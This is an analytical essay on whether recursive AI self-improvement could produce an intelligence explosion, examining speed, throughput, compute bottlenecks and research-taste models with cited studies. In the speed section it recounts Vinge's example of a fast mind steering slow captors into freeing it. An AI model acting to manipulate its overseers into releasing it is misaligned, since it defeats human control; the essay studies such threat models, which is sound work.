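*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats self-amplification as a feature of the whole research process. Its model compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the resulting number is below 1, the effects of an improvement weaken from one cycle to the next. The number depends partly on how well improvements carry over into successor systems, which is the step from G to G′. In this model, the number doesn't have to cross 1 at any particular level of ability, and rising difficulty can later end a self-amplifying period. If the model is right, no test of a system's programming could show by itself whether programming is self-amplifying.

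### From G to the abilities that matter

Even if programming ability explodes, other abilities might improve little. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, and his examples of abilities that might not rise with programming are solving scientific or social problems, waging war and making peace. He distinguishes it from structural obstacles, where no suitable G exists, and manifestation obstacles, where disasters, shortages or a lack of will stop systems from using their abilities. He calls the extent of the correlations "a substantive open question". He suspects that enough abilities will correlate to make any explosion interesting, but he gives no evidence, which could come only from measurements on AI systems.

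The appeal to H′ makes the correlation easier to believe, because a designer doesn't need to have an ability to build it. The engineers who wrote the first chess programs to beat world champions could not have beaten those champions themselves. But a designer needs some way to tell whether it has succeeded. Chess programs win or lose, and code passes or fails its tests. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks where the answer can be checked automatically, and that performance may level off where it can't. Even unlimited computing power might not overcome this. A measure of one kind of ability could then rise without limit while a broader measure did not. In Chalmers's terms, G would fail to track even H′, at least when H is an ability such as wisdom, for which nobody can write a test.

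The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on human beings that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered in his 2012 reply that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant. This is a good answer for H, which is by definition something we care about, but it doesn't work for G. The loop depends on whether systems can build better builders, not on what we care about, and an ability that is very important to us could be useless for designing AI.

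Hutter mostly agrees with the restatement and says that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" defining intelligence. In Hutter's summary, something like intelligence exists, many abilities correlate with it, and those abilities might explode, so intelligence might explode too. This summary adds back the assumption that intelligence exists and the conclusion about it exploding, both of which Chalmers had removed.

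Hutter's remaining complaint is that the argument leaves open what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like. He wonders what an intelligence explosion could mean to outside observers if the result looked to them like random noise. Choosing a specific H partly answers this. If H is the ability to cure diseases, observers will know whether it has exploded even if they can't follow the reasoning. Hutter's question is still unanswered for abilities that have no effect outside the machines.

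### When G is itself more than one ability

Programming is a convenient example of G, but designing AI takes more than programming. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's book, argues that an explosion requires only the abilities involved in increasing intelligence, and that the difficulty of improving at those tasks will limit it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in terms of how good and how fast AI systems are at AI research and development. That ability is a more realistic candidate for G, but it consists of different skills, so the question of whether G is one quantity comes up again.

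The following example is the author's own, and both the formula and the numbers are invented. Suppose that building a better AI system takes two abilities. One is coding ability, x. The other is research judgement, y, which covers things like knowing which experiments are worth running. Both start at 1, and each system builds a successor whose coding ability is

x(next) = 1.5 × √(x·y).

If the maker's coding ability and judgement are equal, its successor codes 50% better than it does. If they are unequal, the lower one limits the successor's coding ability. The table shows how coding ability develops under different assumptions about judgement.

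| Research judgement y | x after 1 generation | after 2 | after 5 | after 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 1.5 | 1.84 | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Rises as x to the power 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.91 | 2.55 | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| Rises as x to the power 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.20 | 6.26 | 25.9 | 3,325 |
| Rises in step with x | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.59 | 57.7 | None |

If judgement stays at 1, coding levels off at 2.25, because 1.5 × √2.25 is 2.25 and a system at that level produces a successor no better than itself. If judgement rises in step with coding, the formula becomes x(next) = 1.5x, and coding grows by half in each generation without limit, passing 100 in generation 12. If judgement rises only as the 0.2 power of coding, it improves by no more than about 22% in total, which raises the ceiling on coding from 2.25 to roughly 2.76.

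In Chalmers's terms, G is coding, and the multiple G′/G is 1.5 × √(y/x). The first premise is true if judgement keeps up with coding, because the multiple then stays at 1.5, but false if judgement lags behind, because the multiple then falls towards 1 as coding improves. So in this example, whether coding is self-amplifying depends on judgement as well as coding. The two are jointly self-amplifying when they rise in step, but if judgement stood still, better coding would soon stop leading to still better coding.

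The 0.9 case falls between these. The premise is strictly false here too, since each gain is smaller than the one before. But coding's ceiling is 3,325, and coding passes 100 in generation 17, only five generations later than when the two abilities rise in exact proportion. With this formula, coding can rise a hundredfold whenever judgement rises faster than coding to the power of about 0.82. An explosion of that size therefore requires the two abilities to rise roughly together, but they don't have to be a single quantity.

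The results also depend on the assumption that neither ability can replace the other. Suppose instead that the successor's coding ability is 1.5 times a weighted average of the two, four fifths coding and one fifth judgement. Then coding grows by more than 20% in every generation even if judgement stays at 1 forever. Such a system would make up for poor judgement by writing more code, for example by running every experiment instead of choosing the best ones. Whether that is possible depends on how much time and computing power the experiments need. If they need little, judgement matters less, but if each one takes months on thousands of chips, a system that can't choose well will waste most of its experiments.

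Tadepalli's model of AI research has a similar pair of quantities, though neither is judgement. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computing on the tasks it has taken over. Progress in AI raises both, which speeds up further research. Raising efficiency works like adding automated researchers. Judgement is harder to model, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists modelling "research taste and vision" as work that remains to be done.

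## Speed: the same thinking done faster

Speed is the easiest of the four kinds of improvement to measure, so a loop that raises it avoids most of the problems with scales. A speed explosion is a rapid rise in how fast AI systems run, caused by AI systems speeding up their successors. It is still an open question whether faster thinking amounts to better thinking, and whether the rest of a research project can speed up too.

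### The speed loop

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff noted that the computing power a dollar bought was doubling about every four years, with people doing all the research. He reasoned that it would double every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones.

Let c be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff's two equations are

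dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first makes the community grow by whatever the year's money buys. The second makes computing get cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community, and setting A to 0.173 gives a four-year doubling when people work alone. Combining them gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R,

in which growth depends on the square of the community's size, and c reaches infinity on a finite date. If each year's spending could buy a second human-sized community at the starting price, that date is about four and a half years away. If the spending is a hundred times smaller, it is still only about 21 and a half years away. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 very likely.

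What grows in his equations is the number of researchers that money can buy, rather than how fast each one thinks. The better-known version, which really is about speed, comes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky that Chalmers quotes. Computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers themselves experience those years. The first doubling takes two years by the calendar. The researchers then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. Since

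2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4,

infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much each discovery has to help for such a loop to run away. He wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as is familiar. If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, growth becomes singular, meaning that speed would exceed every finite level before some fixed date if the equation kept holding.

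Moravec soon decided that this assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. If speed was merely proportional to knowledge, growth was only exponential. When he also let the number of computers rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grew as W² and the singularity returned. In this model, the singularity requires both faster computers and more of them.

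His later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), locates the border more exactly. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate

dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n),

it becomes infinite at time n. An exponent of 1.01 therefore gives a singularity at time 100, while an exponent of exactly 1 gives none. Yet at time 10 the first quantity has grown about 38,000-fold and the second about 22,000-fold. Anyone measuring real progress, with all the noise that involves, would struggle to tell them apart.

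### Why faster need not mean better

Chalmers calls the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion "logically independent". Machines could double in speed forever without getting better at anything, or get better in every generation while each generation took as long as the last.

He adds that the two work well together. If in every two years of its own time a machine builds a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. Without the speed-up, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence take 98 years. With it, the 49th arrives less than a microsecond before the four-year mark, and the machines then run about 560 trillion times as fast as the first one. Speed therefore makes the gains arrive much sooner, but the 10% gain per generation is still a separate assumption, which the speed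 loop does not support.

Hutter's essay on whether intelligence can explode describes a purer case, a simulated society whose whole world is sped up by the same factor. The inhabitants notice no change inside their world, because their clocks, conversations and experiments have all sped up equally. Outside observers see the society's history pass faster, and an inhabitant who looks out sees the outside world slow down. Nobody in the simulation has become cleverer. A speed-up gives an advantage only over something that hasn't sped up, such as a rival or a deadline.

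Such an advantage can still be very large. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A minute for the captors would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would surely find some advice to give them that would also lead to the prisoner's freedom. Vinge called this weak superhumanity, but it is weak only compared with a mind that thinks better. He also wrote that his example of a dog's mind running at very high speed might turn out differently if someone cleverly rewired the mind before speeding it up. The rewiring would improve the quality of the dog's thinking, and speed would then multiply the effect.

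### What longer thinking buys

Speed and quality are harder to separate in practice, because a faster system can take more steps before a deadline, and more steps can produce a better answer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes time as "serial causal depth", the capacity for events to happen one after another. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, however many engineers there were.

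The brain has little depth of this kind. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so whatever a person does in one second takes no more than about 100 steps in a row, even if billions of neurons take part in each. A computer processor of 2013 could run about 10¹⁴ sequential events in a day. Yudkowsky estimates that a human conversation with one remark every five seconds, continued without a break for the past 150,000 years, would contain only about 10¹² remarks. Computers could therefore carry out far longer trains of thought than any human, provided that some method of thinking can use that many steps in a row.

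*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, need this depth and that more parallel computation can't replace it. Researchers can test the idea on reasoning models, which write out their working one token (a word or part of a word) at a time before they answer. Each token depends on those before it, so the length of the working shows roughly how many steps the model took in sequence.

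Some tasks are impossible for a model without those steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on problems such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list. With reasoning switched off, the model's accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, it was almost perfect, and the number of tokens it used rose in proportion to the size of the problem. The model needed no reasoning steps for easier tasks, such as finding the largest number. Its quality is the same in both conditions, but anyone waiting for an answer would call it much more capable with reasoning on.

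The gains vary widely on harder tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between May 2025 and March 2026, giving them far larger token budgets than usual. The budgets cover all the tokens a model reads and writes during a task.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
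|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On average, each doubling of the budget added about 3.5 points on FrontierMath and about 2 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The two software tests are weak evidence either way, because their usual budgets were already large and the increases were small. HealthBench is more informative, because a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

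The value of extra time seems to depend on how good the thinking is. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving with larger budgets. The method also mattered. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at about 16,000 tokens of unbroken reasoning, so McFadyen and colleagues limited each stretch to that length. The models improved further by working in many stretches, summarising earlier work and submitting new answers. They gained 15.5 points on that test when told whether each answer was right, but 8.3 when they had to judge for themselves. Even the lower figure is generous, because it counts correct answers that a model later abandoned.

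Longer thinking can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed questions to elicit this effect. One kind mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and then asks how many fruits there are. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning. The researchers also took five answers to each question from DeepSeek's R1 and ranked them by length. When the question contained five distractions, accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Differences in difficulty can't explain the drop, because each comparison is between answers to the same question. Gema and colleagues found no such drop on ordinary arithmetic tests.

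Difficulty does explain much of the decline in accuracy that others have reported for longer answers. When *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted R1's answers to mathematics problems into ten groups by length, accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short answers and was 44.4% in the longest group. R1 gives longer answers to hard problems, which it would get wrong at any length, so the decline doesn't show that it thinks too long.

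*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the two effects by following the same chains of reasoning as they grow. In its two main models, accuracy among unfinished chains falls after about 2,000 tokens. But the chains that continued from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens improved, by 8.5 points in the smaller model and 20 in the larger. The average fell because chains with right answers tended to finish and drop out of the group. Similarly, the average health of a hospital's patients can fall while every patient is recovering, if the healthiest go home first.

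Still, some of the harm from longer reasoning is probably real. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeatedly sampled trial answers from six models at many stages of their reasoning. On average, final accuracy was between 5.6 and 13.4 points below the highest accuracy at any stage. That gap overstates the loss, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) also finds that models often reach the right answer and then abandon it after further reasoning. Stopping them at the first right answer would raise their scores considerably, but a model would have to know which answer was right.

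The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best length for one model ranged from 1,000 tokens on the easiest mathematics problems to about 7,500 on the hardest. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters mostly for problems a model solves some of the time, rather than those it nearly always solves or can't solve.

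The logic puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) come closest to Vinge's experiment with the dog. Every model failed the hardest ones most of the time, even with large budgets. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used the most tokens, but GPT-5 was more accurate at every level of difficulty and used the fewest. Extra time did not make up for the difference in quality here, though it might if the work were organised in a way that used the time better, as it was on Humanity's Last Exam.

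### How short a generation can get

The speed loop reaches infinity in four years only because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that singular growth always needs something like this when improvement comes in separate generations. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth trip round the loop, and Aₙ the system's ability after it. Growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

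- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

If the sum is infinite, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If ability has a ceiling, even infinitely many generations won't take it past that ceiling. If the sum is finite and ability has no ceiling, all the generations finish within a finite time, and ability passes every level before that time is up.

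Singular growth requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total has no limit. About 12,400 generations finish in the first ten years, and ability is still finite at every later date. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is about 101 years, and growth can be singular even with tiny gains, provided that they add up without limit. Gains, however large, can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly, which is why Ord warns against watching only the doubling time of ability. It can fall towards zero while each generation takes as long as ever, and growth is then very fast but not singular.

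Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to print chips takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. Rewriting the software around a model may take only seconds, but that is a small part of what makes AI systems better, so he expects the gains from it to run out quickly.

If no generation can take less than a month, the doublings in the speed loop take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and after that one month each.

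| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 |
| 3 years 10½ months | 32 | 32 |
| 4 years | Infinite | 64 |
| 5 years | – | 262,144 |
| 6 years | – | About 1.07 billion |

The singularity disappears, but speed still grows 4,096-fold a year. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent, as in Chalmers's combined case, a hundredfold gain in intelligence takes about seven and a half years. It would take four years with no minimum time per generation, and 98 years with no speed-up.

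The table assumes that each month brings one doubling, but a month at 32 times the original speed contains more than two and a half years of work. If the researchers used all of that time as productively as before, speed would go from 32 to 81, then 828, then about 20 trillion, in three months. Even that growth would not be a singularity, so proving that a singularity is impossible provides little reassurance. Ord makes a similar point with a much milder case, in which AI makes progress ten times faster without any further acceleration, and each year brings a decade's worth of change.

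A fixed stretch of waiting limits the loop more severely than the one-month minimum does. Suppose that thinking takes up 60% of a research cycle and waiting the other 40%. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the cycle shrinks to

0.40 + 0.60/100 = 0.406

of its old length, so it is only about 2.5 times shorter. Infinitely fast thinking would do hardly any better. If thinking took up 99% of the cycle, the same speed-up would make it about 50 times shorter. In the speed loop, 40% of the first two-year generation is 9.6 months, and no later generation can be shorter than that. A hundredfold gain in steps of 10% then takes almost 42 years.

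What a faster model still has to wait for depends on where its speed comes from. If chips get faster, the training runs and simulations on them speed up too, much like everything inside Hutter's simulated world. The model then waits only for things outside the computer, such as building a chip factory or running a physical experiment. If the speed comes from software that lets a model think in fewer steps, training the next model may take as long as before.

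Yudkowsky no longer believes in the loop he described in 1996. By 2013 he thought faster hardware was unlikely to drive an intelligence explosion for long, because making a new generation of chips is slow and an AI system would do better to improve its algorithms or spread to existing computers. Processors had also gained little in serial speed since 2004. But he thought it very plausible that the first human-designed AI would use far more steps per thought than necessary, so better algorithms could bring a huge gain in speed, though perhaps only once.

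He also offered a simple test of how much of research is thinking. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that their minds limit the work more than their equipment does. Astronomers, by contrast, use telescopes every available minute. The test works for people thinking at today's speed, but the answer changes as thinking gets faster. In the example above, thinking takes up 60% of the cycle at first but only about 1.5% after the hundredfold speed-up, and doubling its speed again would shorten the cycle by less than 1%.

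## Information throughput: data and experiments

Once thinking takes up only a small part of a research cycle, progress depends on how quickly results arrive. Hutter's simulated society sped up as a whole, but he also considers an agent whose speed can differ from its environment's. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information per action but has less time to think about it, so Hutter says its decisions become better informed but less reasoned. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation but gets fewer of them per hour of its own time.

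His example is someone held up by slow colleagues. Speeding up the colleagues would increase that person's output, but to that person it would feel the same as being slowed down. Speed and information throughput therefore both determine one ratio, the amount of thinking an agent can do per observation. Doubling both thinking speed and information throughput halves the calendar time the work takes but leaves the ratio unchanged, so the ratio doesn't capture everything.

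Hutter suspects that more information or more computing power helps an agent only up to a point if the other stays fixed. An agent with limited computing power could search only some of the world's information, even with instant access to all of it. There may also be a limit to what an agent can do with a fixed amount of information, however long it thinks, though he finds this less clear.

After 100 tosses of a roughly fair coin, for example, an estimate of its bias has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and thinking harder about those tosses will not reduce it. With 10,000 tosses, the standard error falls to half a point. An observer might also weigh the coin, but that would be a new observation.

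### More data, or more from each piece of data

A system can improve by receiving more data or by learning more from the data it has. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill across some range of tasks, taking into account how far new tasks differ from what the system already knows. Skill is only the output of this process, and a system given unlimited experience or prior knowledge can become highly skilled at any number of tasks with little ability to generalise.

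Suppose two systems start with the same prior knowledge and reach the same skill at translation, one after reading a thousand books and the other after reading a million. They would score the same on a translation test, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Its advantage is quality rather than throughput, because it learned the same skill from less data.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that developers can't easily satisfy this definition by adding training data. It adds that Chollet's own tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, may measure aptitude for a particular class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written partly as a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. The argument for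 an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on which definition of intelligence is right. More data and better use of data could both drive improvement, though in practice they would run into different limits.

Training data may soon run short. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts instead, so the supply of data depends largely on computing power.

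### What models learn from an experiment

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how efficiently AI models and human experts learn from experiments. The eight tasks are AI research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposes experiments, a separate AI coder runs them on a single chip, and the model interprets the results. The coder is the same in every run. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

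The researchers recruited 24 experts to do the same job with the same coder, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the standard. A model's compute multiplier measures how efficiently it uses experiments compared with that standard. If the best expert attempt uses 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model uses 20 to reach the same score, the multiplier is 2.

GPT-4, from 2023, has an estimated multiplier of 0.03, so an expert could match its final result with about 3% of the chip time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, reaches 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Models have therefore become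 much quicker at reaching a good result, but their final results are improving no faster than before.

This differs somewhat from Chollet's kind of efficiency, because he wants comparisons to control for prior knowledge, and a language model has read far more than any expert. But for a self-improvement loop, it doesn't matter whether a model needs fewer experiments because it reasons well or because it remembers similar ones.

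The tasks suit the models in one important way, because each has a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

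None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a newly invented component. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the absence may reflect the tasks and the time limit as much as the models.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested something close to Hutter's case of a faster agent in an unchanged environment. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to predict results and specify when it would abandon an experiment, and its compute efficiency rose by an estimated 38%. The benefit is uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from a 14% loss to more than a doubling.

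In the one small test available, faster chips did not raise the ratings of an AI research agent's papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved the agent from Nvidia's A6000 chips to its more powerful H100s on eight projects, with three trials of each. An automated reviewer's average rating of the resulting papers went from 4.51 to 4.26. These ratings are a rough guide, because automated reviewers rated such papers more generously than people did. The paper concludes that the agent was limited by its experiment design. Extra throughput is of little use to an agent that runs the wrong experiments.

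### Can researchers replace computing power?

For an AI system doing AI research, the environment consists mostly of experiments, which need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. If a company suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

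They might find ways to manage with fewer experiments. Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function, which here takes the form

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is effective research effort, K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The important parameter is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. If σ is exactly 1, F = K^γ·L^(1−γ), and with a fixed stock of chips, research effort has no ceiling but grows more slowly than labour.

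If γ = ½ and computing power stays at 1, the formula simplifies to (½ + ½√L)² for σ = 2 and to 2L/(L + 1) for σ = ½. The table shows how much research effort rises as labour increases.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 0.83 (mild complements) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

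The values in the top three rows are fairly close together with ten times the labour but far apart with a thousand times. Past experience with modest increases in staff is therefore a poor guide to what a vast AI workforce could do.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Their method uses the fact that computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that minimises its costs will respond by using more computing power per researcher, and this response will be stronger if one input can more easily replace the other.

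The main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is σ = 2.58. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of computing, a company uses about six times as much computing power per researcher. Labour and computing power would then be good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop a feedback loop driven by better software.

But perhaps researchers need experiments of a certain size, not just computing power. Something that works in a tiny model may fail in a large one, and the largest models keep growing. In another version of their model, Whitfill and Wu replace computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, because training runs have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. Companies have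 still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that researchers can't easily substitute for these experiments. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

So the same 27 observations support opposite answers, depending on what counts as an input. The data are also weak. A report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing at a third of its spending on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one, though the two figures may separate research from training differently.

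An error in the ratio would affect σ unless the ratio was wrong by the same factor everywhere. The researchers acknowledge that a ratio that changed over time would do the most damage to the alternative version, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Companies' response to prices can then be estimated only from changes in staff numbers.

The main estimate also depends on how one calculates the price of computing. In one of the paper's checks, a different calculation gives a σ of 0.89, which makes the inputs complements. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar to the main estimate. The two fall on opposite sides of 1, though the check's estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. The practical difference may be small, since with γ = ½ a σ of 0.89 allows research effort to rise more than 300-fold before it reaches the ceiling.

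### The dispute over the bottleneck

A few months before that paper, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that chips were unlikely to hold the loop back in its early stages. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Sceptics had pointed to estimates from the rest of the economy, where labour and capital are usually complements. An elasticity of substitution of 0.7, as estimated for American manufacturing, would limit AI software progress to about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers there were.

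Forethought replies that these estimates cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster, and that they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. It also finds a limit below ten implausible. With unlimited expert labour, researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures early, and a washing-machine factory has no comparable ways to save. The limit of ten is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers. Forethought put the chance that software progress explodes despite the bottleneck at 10% to 40%.

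Better algorithms might also ease the bottleneck. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that they have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If an experiment needs half as much computing power, a company can run twice as many. This helps less if the experiments have to keep pace with the largest models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more powerful, so the gap between a small experiment and the frontier stays as wide as before.

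Forethought also responded to the objection that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. Over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which σ is zero and only near-frontier experiments count. It is weaker evidence about an explosion on fixed hardware, because companies' computing power grew rapidly throughout that decade.

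Much depends on how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth the size of a full training run, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one full run. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind makes no difference to whether an explosion happens, though one that keeps growing would. In the formula, doubling what researchers learn from each experiment doubles the ceiling, just as doubling K does. The compute multiplier of 2.3 that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved would raise a ceiling of 2 to 4.6.

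Better predictions would save experiments too, because researchers could skip those whose results are already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. A naive guess is that the next score will equal the last one. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the best accuracy that chance variation allows. Throughput therefore depends partly on the quality of the models' predictions, and a loop that improves how models learn could keep raising the limit on throughput. Whether that would work at the scale of the largest models is unknown, because every task in this test ran on a single chip.

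Chips could still slow the loop considerably without imposing a ceiling. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) considered a case where σ is exactly 1 and computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending. A thousandfold increase in labour then raises research effort only tenfold. Under these assumptions, their estimates of the return on research labour fall to a third of their original values, all below the level at which progress would keep accelerating.

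The elasticity might also change over time. In an online discussion of his paper with Wu, Whitfill suggested that if σ started above 1 and later fell below it, an explosion could begin and then fizzle out.

More recent work has not produced a better estimate. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but applies it to substitution between research tasks. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the model leaves out computing power for experiments, so that figure doesn't account for this bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggests experiments in which a company randomly varies how much labour and computing power its teams get. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

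Such data would be more informative now than in 2024, because the companies are changing how they divide their chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. AIs that do research now use the same chips as their experiments, so a company that runs more of these AIs has fewer chips left for experiments unless it buys more.

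Other sciences may face tighter limits than AI research. An AI system can quickly test a change to a small model, but progress in biology may depend on results that are slower, noisier or more expensive to obtain. A feedback loop could therefore make AI systems far better at AI research while the time cells take to grow still slowed their work in biology.

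## Parallel copies: many systems at once

Each human scientist takes decades to train, but an AI system needs training only once, and anyone with enough chips can then run many copies of it. In 1985, Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand people were behind the advance of computer science. He thought there could be 10,000 duplicates of the first machine to match a human in several fields within about ten years of its creation. Some writers call this a population explosion, because the number of AI systems doing research shoots up without any of them having to be faster or cleverer than the first.

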